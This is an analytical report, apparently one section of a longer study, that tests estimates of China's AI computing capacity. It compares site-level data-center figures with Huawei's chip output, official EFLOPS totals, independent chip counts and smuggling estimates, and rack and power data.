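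AI developers reveal little about hardware either. The AI platform Hugging Face looked for evidence of which chips top models used and found none for at least 40 percent of them. Among the notable developers it examined, only Zhipu had named Ascends in published training documents, although the press had widely reported that DeepSeek used them. Some of the information appeared only in Chinese-language announcements. Developers that name a chip rarely say which building it was in.

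The state's preference for domestic chips therefore makes it easier to guess which type of chip a state-funded site holds, but harder to count the chips in the country.

### Huawei's output as a ceiling

Even a rough production estimate can rule out some claims about individual sites. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis (2025) estimated 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's model uses some of SemiAnalysis' estimates of memory production.

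Memory determines the mix for 2026:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Share of Huawei's 2026 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make in volume | About 44% |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | About 37% |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM for 240,000, smuggled HBM for 80,000 | About 19% |

The 1.5 million chips total 880,000 H100-equivalents. The largest group, the 950PR, has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei designed it for prefill, a stage of inference. A site whose owner says it trains models probably doesn't hold many of them, so the supply for training sites is closer to 500,000 H100-equivalents.

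The ceiling will not rise quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Smuggling or a return to slower memory could raise that number.

Huawei's production also limits how much power capacity its chips can fill. At 1,350 to 1,800 watts of IT power per chip, its entire 2026 output would fill 2.0 to 2.7 gigawatts. Three projects in Ulanqab alone are planned to total about 3.7 gigawatts, so either they will take years to fill or much of their hardware will come from other suppliers.

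The same test works for single sites:

- Envision's campus in Ulanqab, planned for 2 gigawatts, went into operation in August 2026, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). At a PUE of 1.4, it could hold about a million 910Cs. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026, so the campus can't have opened full of them.
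- Z.ai, the developer also known as Zhipu, has started up a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips, Tom's Hardware reports, without a location. Filling it would take about 520,000 910Cs. Tom's Hardware itself observes that China can build a shell of that size much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.
- DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Huawei is likely to make in 2026, so it is possible if DeepSeek has priority or waits until 2027. Even at 1,800 watts each, the chips would need less than 300 megawatts, under a third of the gigawatt that DeepSeek reportedly wants to build.

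Epoch AI's own estimates pass the test, but its estimate for the VNET campus passes only narrowly. Epoch AI assumes that the campus had 162,000 910Cs by December 2025, more than a quarter of the roughly 610,000 it estimates Huawei had made by the end of that year. If chips enter use three months after they are sold, Huawei would have had to deliver these by about September. ByteDance could have been that large a customer, but the result is a reason to look for evidence of other chips in Ulanqab.

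The ceiling covers only Huawei, but Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of their own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of domestic AI compute production, which would bring the total for all Chinese makers in 2026 to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The other companies compete with Huawei for memory and, in many cases, for production lines at the chip manufacturer SMIC, whose most advanced stable process was already running at over 93 percent of capacity. A sudden increase in one of these companies' output would therefore probably be partly offset by lower output at Huawei.

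Because the ceiling is national, an analyst should subtract each site's chips from it instead of testing each site separately. Horinger and the VNET campus together account for 267,000 910Cs, or 29 percent of those sold by March 2026. If the Qingyang project also uses the 910C, its 144,000 chips would bring the total to 411,000. That would leave fewer than 500,000 from those sales for all other buyers in the country, including the state carriers and the cities outside the hubs.

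## Checking site estimates against China's national totals

The three sites that Epoch AI has sized in or near the official clusters hold an estimated 236,000 H100-equivalents, or about 233 EFLOPS in FP16. Smaller sites in Qinghai and Xinjiang add a reported 25 EFLOPS. Together, these sites make up about 10 percent of China's official total of 2,592 EFLOPS for September 2026. If that total is sound, an analyst can use it to estimate how much capacity a list of sites is missing. To judge whether it is sound, the analyst needs to know what it counts and whether any outside evidence supports it.

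### The official series

MIIT and the NDA both publish totals, and at first they agreed. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives MIIT's count of 788 EFLOPS for the end of June 2025. Two months later the head of the NDA, Liu Liehong, gave almost the same number, 780,000 PFLOPS (780 EFLOPS), according to China Daily (2025). The NDA's annual report put the total at 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) at the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (CCPIT, 2026). *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reports the same number from a national survey of data resources, which probably repeats the NDA's count.

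Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) dates MIIT's next figure to the end of March 2026. Reporting from an event where Liu Liehong spoke, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gave 1.88 million PFLOPS for the same date.

The figures then diverged. MIIT counted 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, while Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2.4 million PFLOPS for the same date (Internet Info Agency, 2026). An NDA official announced 2.45 million PFLOPS for the end of July, according to Gao and Xiang's Xinhua report, *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026). MIIT's latest count is 2,592 EFLOPS, from a press conference that Zhou and Zhao (2026) covered in October in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*.

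| End of | EFLOPS | Who gave the figure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | Calculated from MIIT's growth rate | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | NDA | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | 2.43 million |
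| July 2026 | 2,450 | NDA | 2.48 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | MIIT | 2.62 million |

The last column is each total divided by 0.989 PFLOPS, the H100's peak FP16 speed. The value for September 2025 follows from MIIT's statement that capacity grew 146 percent in the year to September 2026. The same calculation works for June, since 2,185 EFLOPS is 177 percent more than 788. MIIT therefore evidently treats its figures as one series.

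The calculated value implies that capacity rose by about 536 EFLOPS in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 266 in the quarter before and 292 in the quarter after. That increase equals the combined speed of about 540,000 H100s, or roughly that of all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. Operators may have switched on an unusual amount of hardware that winter. But the December figure is the only one in that stretch that comes from the NDA, and some of the increase may be older capacity that nobody had counted before.

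Growth since then has been steadier. If capacity keeps rising by 407 EFLOPS a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it will reach about 9,500 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, close to the goal reported in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

### Why older totals do not fit

Extending the series back before 2025 would be unreliable. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, reported 280 EFLOPS of total computing capacity at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity. Going from 90 to 788 EFLOPS in six months would have required the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. Gu reported that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024, which fits the newer series much better.

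The most likely explanation is that the older series used FP32, in which AI chips are many times slower. The 105 EFLOPS goal for 2025, which follows from MIIT's 2023 action plan, very probably belongs to the older series too, so China may have exceeded it by far less than a comparison with 1,590 EFLOPS suggests.

Still older figures were calculated on a different basis. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) put the national total for 2020 at 135 EFLOPS, counting servers but not personal computers or phones, and excluding Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Intelligent computing made up more than 40 percent of that total. By the end of 2024 its share was supposedly 32 percent, although AI computing had grown the fastest.

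### What FP16 totals can be compared with

Chinese planners use a different number format for each kind of computing. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）* set 2025 targets of 14 EFLOPS of general computing in FP32, 25 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in FP16 and 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing in FP64 (64 bits per number). These targets can't meaningfully be added up to 41 EFLOPS because their formats differ. Some documents give no format. The Beijing municipal government's glossary equates 1 EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, but five of them have a combined peak of only about half an EFLOPS in FP64.

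Comparing figures across formats can produce large errors. In April 2026, The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post article, compared MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS with the Chinese machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers. If the 6,000-fold ratio is right, those machines total only about 0.3 EFLOPS. The article called the difference a possible "dark pool" of compute.

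The Top500 list ranks single machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations in FP64. Owners submit results voluntarily, and China has stopped submitting its best machines. MIIT's total adds up the FP16 capacity of AI chips in data centers across the country. Comparing the two figures directly would make Huawei's Horinger campus, at about 80 EFLOPS, 44 times as powerful as El Capitan, the American machine that led the list with 1.8 EFLOPS.

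The article warned that the two figures are not directly comparable, and said that MIIT's total would shrink to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard. Even that range is probably too high. It comes from dividing MIIT's total by 8 to 16, which is about right for an H100, but the H20 is roughly 150 times slower in FP64 than in FP16, and China has bought about 1.5 million H20s.

The word "dark" is also misleading, because an MIIT vice minister had announced the total at a press conference. The Star points out that the United States publishes no national figure for AI compute, because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways. So an analyst adding up American sites has no official total to check the sum against.

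### Counting the chips

The best outside check on China's total is a count of the chips the country could have obtained. ChinaTalk made one in early 2026, and it covers three groups of chips inside China:

| Origin | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.40 to 0.57 million | H20s, at 0.22 million |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million | 0.19 to 1.35 million | Chips smuggled in 2025, at 0.31 million |
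| Domestic | 0.90 million | 0.56 to 1.10 million | Huawei's Ascends, at 0.70 million |
| Total | 1.82 million | | |

ChinaTalk's headline figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes about 1 million that it estimated Chinese companies could use in other countries. China's official total covers capacity in China, so the comparable ChinaTalk figure is 1.82 million.

That number is close to the official totals, 13 percent above the NDA's for December 2025 and 5 percent below MIIT's for March 2026. ChinaTalk compares chips at 8-bit speed and officials use FP16, but for most of these chips the ratio to an H100 is nearly the same either way. ChinaTalk seems to have reached its number without using the official totals. A reader pointed out the NDA's figure in a comment below the article and asked whether it changed the estimate.

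The two counts cover somewhat different hardware. ChinaTalk included chips that are still in boxes or have burned out, which would make its total too high, but left out gaming chips, such as the RTX 4090s in the Urumqi tender. Beijing's glossary defines an intelligent computing center broadly, as one that runs on graphics processors, reprogrammable chips and similar hardware, so the official total may include gaming chips.

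The official figure may also be too high because of how owners reported chip speeds. Officials have not said in any of their announcements whether owners halved Nvidia's advertised speeds to remove the effect of sparsity. Imported and smuggled chips make up half of ChinaTalk's total. If every owner reported these chips at the advertised speed, the official total would be about 50 percent too high.

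### How much was smuggled

Smuggling is the least certain part of the count. ChinaTalk started from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and used a similar model for 2025. After news broke of a criminal case alleging a $2.5 billion scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

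Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It approaches the number from two sides:

- **Diversion:** Epoch AI added up chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains. They come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent. Epoch AI reduced this for false or unproven allegations, then raised it for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of the total had come to light. The result was 530,000.
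- **Resale:** Following CNAS, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and reached 700,000.

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree mostly about which kinds of chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips and ChinaTalk's is 378,000, but Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, which are more than twice as fast as an H100. If Epoch AI's smuggling estimate replaced ChinaTalk's, the total inside China would be 2.0 million.

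### How far the agreement supports the official total

The outside estimates share many inputs. ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei's output from Epoch AI, both smuggling models build on CNAS's work, and the ChinaTalk analyst commented on Epoch AI's report before publication. An error in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production would therefore appear in both organizations' estimates.

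The ranges are also too wide to check the official total closely. ChinaTalk's three ranges add up to between 1.15 million and 3.0 million H100-equivalents. The real range is narrower because all three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but the NDA could have announced 1,300 or 2,500 EFLOPS for December 2025 and still have matched. The comparison makes it unlikely that officials have inflated the total several times over, for example by including every planned site, but it cannot show whether the total is 20 percent too high.

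A second test uses only recent growth, so it doesn't depend on how many chips China had before. From December 2025 to September 2026, the official total rose by about 1,000 EFLOPS, or 1.0 million H100-equivalents. On Epoch AI's estimates, Chinese chipmakers will produce about 1.1 million in all of 2026, or about 0.8 million in nine months. Imports, smuggled chips and older chips that officials had previously missed could easily account for the other 0.2 million.

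The increase in the second half of 2025 is harder to explain. The official total rose by 0.8 million H100-equivalents in those six months, after legal H20 sales had largely stopped. Chinese chipmakers produced perhaps 0.7 million in the whole year, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling that year is 0.48 million. If half of this supply came in the second half, it would add only about 0.6 million, so some of the official increase probably came from better counting.

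### An estimate from demand

ChinaTalk also tried to work out how much compute China's AI industry needs, and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the same as its headline figure for supply. The calculation has four steps:

1. Running models for users and companies keeps about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock.
2. Chips in service are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so this work needs 431,000.
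3. Training new models needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
4. Only about 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are at work at any moment, so the country must own 2.8 million.

The result depends heavily on the percentage used in the last step. Using 30 percent instead of 20 would give 1.9 million, and using 10 percent would give 5.6 million. The step also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 chips already include idle ones. Only about 270,000 would be in use at an average moment, and dividing that number by 20 percent gives 1.4 million.

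The official utilization rate does not help in choosing a better number. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that 71.4 percent of the country's computing facilities were in use in June, but this probably refers to racks, and a rack in use can be full of idle chips. Using 71.4 percent in the last step would give only 780,000 H100-equivalents, not much more than Huawei's chips alone.

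Chinese companies also meet part of their demand with chips in other countries, so even a perfect estimate of this kind would not show how much compute is in China. The match between ChinaTalk's two numbers adds very little support to the official total. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both numbers could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

### Whether officials count smuggled chips

Officials have probably counted at least some of the smuggled chips. In April 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization passed on instructions for a national computing census by the NDRC, MIIT and the NDA. The agencies asked companies how many chips each site had and what share were domestic. Asking for the domestic share makes sense only if the count includes foreign chips, and the notice did not exclude chips that the United States had banned from export.

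Owners also have limited reason to hide these chips from Beijing. Epoch AI notes that selling them is not illegal inside China, and some buyers name them in public tenders. But an owner may still worry about how the chips passed Chinese customs, or about American sanctions if the data leaked. Operators of state-funded sites have had another reason to keep quiet since November 2025, when Beijing barred foreign AI chips from those projects.

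ChinaTalk's count is 1.36 million H100-equivalents without smuggled chips, about 0.25 million below the NDA's total for December 2025. Including smuggled chips puts the count 0.2 million above that total. These differences would fit a census that found roughly half of the smuggled chips, but ordinary errors in the estimates of domestic production could explain them just as well.

### Racks and electricity

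The national rack count can be used to check power estimates. CCPIT reports that China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, and Xinhua specifies that these were in use. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they add up to 34.3 gigawatts of IT power.

CAICT's electricity figures for 2023 imply an average of 2.1 kilowatts per rack. Huanqiu reports an average PUE of 1.42 for the country's computing centers in mid-2025, so a fully loaded standard rack would draw about 3.55 kilowatts including overhead. The average rack therefore used 59 percent of that amount, just below the 60 to 80 percent that Epoch AI expects of large data centers.

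CAICT belongs to MIIT, so this is not an independent test. Ulanqab's electricity use and rack count provide a better one, though for only one city, and they work out to 2.0 kilowatts per rack. If every rack in the national total used 2.0 to 2.1 kilowatts, together they would use 240 to 250 billion kilowatt-hours a year. An independent estimate of data center electricity use far below that would be a reason to doubt the national rack count.

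Even an accurate rack count is a poor measure of AI compute. Epoch AI's estimates for the three Chinese sites imply 190 to 560 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that density, the official AI total for December 2025 would need 3 to 8.5 gigawatts, or 8 to 25 percent of the power implied by the rack count. Officials could therefore have overstated AI compute by half without making the rack count look wrong.

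The rack count shows the same jump as the compute series. It rose by 2.75 million in the 18 months to June 2025, when MIIT counted 10.85 million racks, and then by 2.88 million in the next six months. AI construction may have sped up that much, but both series accelerate when the source changes from MIIT to the NDA, which suggests that the NDA also counts more sites.

### Hohhot

City totals are small enough to compare with individual sites. Lian (2026) puts Hohhot's computing capacity above 125,000 PFLOPS, of which 96 percent is intelligent computing. The intelligent share is about 120,000 PFLOPS, or about 121,000 H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI is right about the chips at the VNET campus in Ulanqab, that campus alone would have as much.

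Huawei's campus is the only site near Hohhot with a detailed outside estimate, and its share of the city's total depends heavily on the date. The figures in the table use the current ratio of 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the buildings that Epoch AI thinks were running.

| End of | Huawei buildings running | IT power | PFLOPS | Share of 120,000 PFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 20,000 | 17% |
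| May 2026 | 1 and 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 | 34% |
| August 2026 | 1, 4 and 5 | 170 MW | 80,000 | 67% |

Lian published the figure in June 2026 but presents it as an achievement of the five-year plan that ended in 2025, so the first row is probably the right comparison. Lian also reports that Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business, and the computing provider Paratera each have systems of at least 10,000 chips in Hohhot. With 10,000 chips each, they would together add 3,000 PFLOPS if the chips were H20s and 20,000 if they were H100s. An analyst can then account for 19 to 33 percent of the city's total.

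The remaining 80,000 to 97,000 PFLOPS would have to be in the roughly 60 other computing centers that Inner Mongolia Daily counts in Hohhot. Those centers would have to average about 1,300 to 1,600 PFLOPS each, a little more than the Urumqi park has in operation. This is believable, although many of the centers may do no AI work. The comparison shows no sign that the total is exaggerated, but at least two-thirds of it remains unconfirmed.

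Hohhot looks much less likely to meet its next target. The city wants to reach 400,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2026, an increase equal to about 278,000 H100s. That would take a quarter of what Chinese chipmakers are likely to produce this year. The three Huawei buildings due to open in 2026 would supply less than a third of the increase.

### Why the two agencies differ

The two figures for June 2026 differ by 10 percent, or 215 EFLOPS, which is nearly the compute of three Horinger campuses. Neither agency has published an explanation, but several are possible.

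MIIT may leave out small sites. The ministry ran its own survey in early 2025, and the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told companies in *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) to register every center with more than 100 standard racks, or 250 kilowatts. Beijing's glossary classes centers up to that size as "edge" data centers, which companies put close to users. A site just below the limit could hold about 180 of Huawei's 910C chips, so closing the gap would take roughly 1,600 such sites. There may not be that many with AI chips, and leaving out small sites probably explains only part of the difference.

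The agencies may also start counting a site at different stages. The NDA's July announcement refers to capacity that is "built" (已建成), while MIIT's rack figures cover racks in operation. A finished hall with no customers yet could therefore appear in the NDA's total but not in MIIT's. The NDA may also rely more than MIIT on local governments, which have reasons to overstate capacity.

Mixing the two sources creates false trends. Capacity appears to grow 12 percent in a month if MIIT's June figure is compared with the NDA's July figure, but 2 percent if Hu's June figure is used instead. Comparing regional shares also requires care. Hu put nearly 90 percent of capacity in the eight hubs in June. A month later, the NDA put more than 85 percent in the hubs and the three coordination zones together. Both can be true only if the NDA's "more than 85 percent" was close to 90.

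In September 2026 Xinhua carried a report that acknowledged an "unclear resource base" (资源底数不清) as one of the challenges facing MIIT's national computing platform. By then companies had already been through MIIT's survey and the joint census, only three months apart. According to its notice, the census was meant to establish the scale and structure of computing capacity, which suggests that the agencies were not satisfied with the numbers they had.

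The figures for newer capacity may be the least certain. The NDA's monitoring platform covered 73 percent of the national total in March 2026 but only 59 percent in July. Over those four months, the total grew by 570 EFLOPS, while the monitored part grew by only 80. The NDA presumably relies on reports from companies and local governments for the remaining 41 percent. An analyst should therefore record the mid-2026 total as a range of about 2,200 to 2,400 EFLOPS, and note that chip counts support that range only to within a factor of about 1.5.

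## Finding compute outside the hubs and behind restrictions on information

Chinese officials publish how much AI compute the country has, but outsiders can match only a small part of it to buildings. The sites at Zhangbei, Horinger and Ulanqab account for about 9 percent of MIIT's total for September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, lists two more Chinese sites: a Huawei campus in Wuhu and the first part of Envision's campus in Ulanqab.

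| Site | Hub | IT power | H100-equivalents | Share of official total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 123,000 | 5% |
| Huawei, Horinger | Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 | 3% |
| Huawei, Wuhu | Yangtze River Delta | 197 MW | 53,000 | 2% |
| Envision, Ulanqab | Inner Mongolia | 118 MW | 48,000 | 2% |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | 169 MW | 32,000 | 1% |
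| Total | | 875 MW | 337,000 | 13% |

Envision's entry is much smaller than the company's publicity suggested. Envision plans 2 gigawatts, but Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) puts the first phase at 120 megawatts, which Envision has allocated to two Chinese technology companies. Epoch AI counts the site as running from November 1, almost three months after Envision announced that the site had opened.

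Revised estimates can change the 13 percent even if nothing new is built. On November 6 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents while leaving its power estimate almost unchanged. It had assumed the campus held about 101,000 Ascend 910Cs, and now assumes four types of chip, including 84,000 Nvidia H20s. Huawei's ownership of a site is therefore weaker evidence of Huawei chips than it seemed at Horinger. The estimate for Zhangbei has changed even more. A table that Epoch AI published with a June 2026 article listed 66,000 H100-equivalents there for September 2025, and the current figure for that date is 16,000.

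In July 2026 the NDA reported that more than 85 percent of the country's AI capacity was in the eight hubs and the three coordination zones. Applying that share to the September total gives at least 2,200 EFLOPS inside those areas and at most 390 outside. The five sites are all in hubs and together supply about 333 EFLOPS. That leaves nearly 1,900 EFLOPS in the hubs and zones beyond what the five sites supply, almost five times the maximum for the rest of the country. The official map covers most of the missing compute but is too coarse to show where the buildings are.

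### Why coverage of China is lower than coverage of the world

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The 13 percent figure for China is not strictly comparable, because it uses MIIT's total while the global figure uses Epoch AI's own estimates of chip sales. But even the bottom of the global range is more than twice the Chinese figure.

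Part of the difference comes from Epoch AI's database having started with only American sites. In November 2025 it had 13, which held about 15 percent of the chips delivered worldwide. By September 2026 it had 86 sites, three of them Chinese. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which charts the data, attributes the small number of Chinese sites to the limits of what open sources can verify. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Epoch AI raised the Chinese count to at least five within two months.

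The other reason is that American compute is more concentrated. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* are all in the United States and together hold 4.85 million H100-equivalents, 14 times as much as the five Chinese sites. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has more than four times the compute of the five Chinese sites combined. Researchers who start with the biggest buildings can therefore quickly account for a large part of the American total. In China they would find much less, even if they missed none of the largest sites.

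An older dataset had similar trouble. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared its list of Chinese systems with estimates by the research firm IDC of the country's total FP16 capacity:

| End of | Capacity in the dataset | IDC's total for China | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 EFLOPS | 75 EFLOPS | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 EFLOPS | 155 EFLOPS | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 EFLOPS | 260 EFLOPS | 13% |
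| 2023 | 41.8 EFLOPS | 417 EFLOPS | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 EFLOPS | 725 EFLOPS | 20% |

IDC's total included systems too small for the older dataset, so that dataset's coverage of large systems was probably somewhat higher. The older dataset relied mainly on company statements and press reports, while the newer one includes only sites with a building that researchers can examine in satellite images. Satellite work has therefore made the data on located compute more reliable, but it has not increased the share of total compute that researchers have located.

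### Where the rest could be

The five sites average 385 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that density, the 2.3 million H100-equivalents still missing would need about 5.9 gigawatts of IT power, which could be spread across 59 sites of 100 megawatts or nearly 300 sites of 20 megawatts.

Epoch AI acknowledges that many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Those in Jiangsu, a coastal province inside the Yangtze River Delta hub, may be far smaller than that. If one in ten of the province's 284 data centers did AI work, each of those would have about 2,300 PFLOPS and need only 6 megawatts. Jiangsu had 4 percent of the national total at the end of 2025, so a few regions like it could contain a large part of the missing compute.

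Many such halls are in cities. Tao found that the most advanced AI facilities were concentrated in China's largest and economically strongest cities, and that many data centers in the west still did general computing and storage. Yet three of Epoch AI's five sites are in Inner Mongolia and a fourth is in a rural county north of Beijing. New campuses on open grassland are much easier to find than halls in Shenzhen or Shanghai, so the satellite record may exaggerate how much of China's AI compute has moved inland.

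Three of the hubs are too large to help much with this problem. Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area together cover roughly 630,000 square kilometers, more than metropolitan France, and have some 430 million inhabitants. One set of sharp images of all three would cost about $9.5 million at the lowest price that FAS found. A government could afford that, but its analysts would have to sort through an enormous number of industrial roofs. Factories, hospitals and shopping centers have cooling units and backup generators, as data centers do. Among these buildings, analysts could easily overlook the approved projects on Shanghai's 2023 list that have a design power of 18 megawatts.

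Older data centers could account for another large part. Epoch AI mostly covers sites that began operating in 2024 or later. IDC's figure for the end of 2023, 417 EFLOPS, is 16 percent of the current official total and more than the five sites supply. Some of the chips in use then have since failed, been moved or become too slow to be worth running. But owners can put new chips into old halls, as Alibaba did at Zhangbei. If a hall already had enough cooling, which Alibaba's did not, an upgrade might leave no visible trace.

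Underground data centers are harder to measure, but they aren't always secret. Tencent publicized the one it built in tunnels under a hill at Gui'an, in Guizhou. The rock hides the size of the halls and any later work inside them. Cool air reduces the need for outdoor cooling equipment, so counting fans won't give a good estimate of the site's power. An analyst who knows about the tunnels can still look for power lines and the vents that release heat. Planners gave Guizhou mainly storage and offline work, so its underground data centers may contain relatively few AI chips.

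Military sites may not account for any of the gap. MIIT and the NDA compile their totals from surveys of companies and from local governments, and may not count computers that the armed forces own. If they don't, the military's compute would come on top of the 2,592 EFLOPS, and outsiders could learn nothing about it even from a complete list of civilian sites.

Some of the missing compute is probably in places that analysts already watch. Ulanqab's running racks represent roughly 1.15 gigawatts, and the VNET and Envision campuses account for only about 30 percent of that. Alibaba Cloud runs almost half of the city's data centers, and nobody outside the company knows how many of them hold AI chips. Buying new images of known campuses in Ulanqab may therefore find compute more cheaply than searching another province.

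### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in other countries, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This overseas compute is three times what the five located sites hold, but China's official total excludes it, so it can't explain any of the gap.

The estimate comes from a simulation that assigned a range of possible values to each uncertain quantity, drew from those ranges many thousands of times, and took the median result. The inputs included sites in Southeast Asia for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and capacity rented from American, European and other Asian data centers. ByteDance's site with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, was the largest source of uncertainty. A few projects, such as one by the company INF Tech, had confirmed chip counts, so their ranges could be narrower. ChinaTalk then multiplied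 the sum to allow for undiscovered rentals. It chose the multiplier by judgment, and the result depends directly on that choice.

The buildings are fairly easy to find. Epoch AI lists two data centers in Johor that belong to the company DayOne, and satellite companies can photograph Malaysia as easily as the United States. But outsiders don't have a list of the customers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served firms based in China, and none would answer. ChinaTalk wants the United States to require cloud companies to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. Outsiders could learn more about this part of China's compute from such a rule than from another year of satellite images.

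ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on these chips, because of network delays. A reader objected that distance from China should not matter for training, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably the larger obstacle. The reader is right about a single large site such as the one in Johor, where the chips exchange data with each other, not with China. ChinaTalk's doubt makes more sense for capacity spread across many small rentals, which would be hard to combine into one training run.

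Analysts should count compute rented overseas separately from hub capacity. An estimate of what models ByteDance can build this year should include it, but another government could cut it off in a crisis, and a combined total would hide that risk. The overseas chips are also often newer than those Chinese companies can obtain at home, so a company's best hardware may be in a country that the hub map doesn't cover.

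### Laws and access rules

China has widened its secrecy laws while building the hubs. Article 4 of the revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect in July 2023, covers state secrets and intelligence as well as other documents, data, materials and items related to national security and interests. The law does not define those interests, so it could cover a record of a computing park's power supply.

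The authorities had already begun to act against companies that gather information for foreign clients. In March 2023 they raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm, and detained five Chinese employees. In April police questioned staff of the consulting firm Bain in Shanghai. Both events came before the revised law took effect, so they are evidence of a broader crackdown rather than of the new wording. An analyst who reads Chinese filings from abroad faces little personal risk, but a local researcher whom that analyst pays to photograph a substation or question an operator could be in serious trouble.

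The revised State Secrets Law followed in May 2024. Article 64 requires agencies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could have some adverse effect if it leaked. This makes it much easier for an official to justify withholding a data center's energy review. The effect on research is hard to document because outsiders can't notice the absence of a file that an agency never posted. But the law has not stopped publication. The 13th Division in Xinjiang posted its approval for the Hami power supply in 2025, and Epoch AI used a local government announcement from September 2026 to date a Huawei building at Horinger.

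China's mapping rules mainly hinder checks on the ground. Under Article 8 of the Surveying and Mapping Law, foreigners need government approval and a Chinese partner to survey in China. The shifted coordinates on Chinese maps, which caused problems for the student atlas of the Zhangjiakou cluster, also affect researchers abroad. Because they can point to a neighboring building, they are a bigger problem in a crowded Shanghai industrial park than in Zhangbei, where the next large building may belong to the same company.

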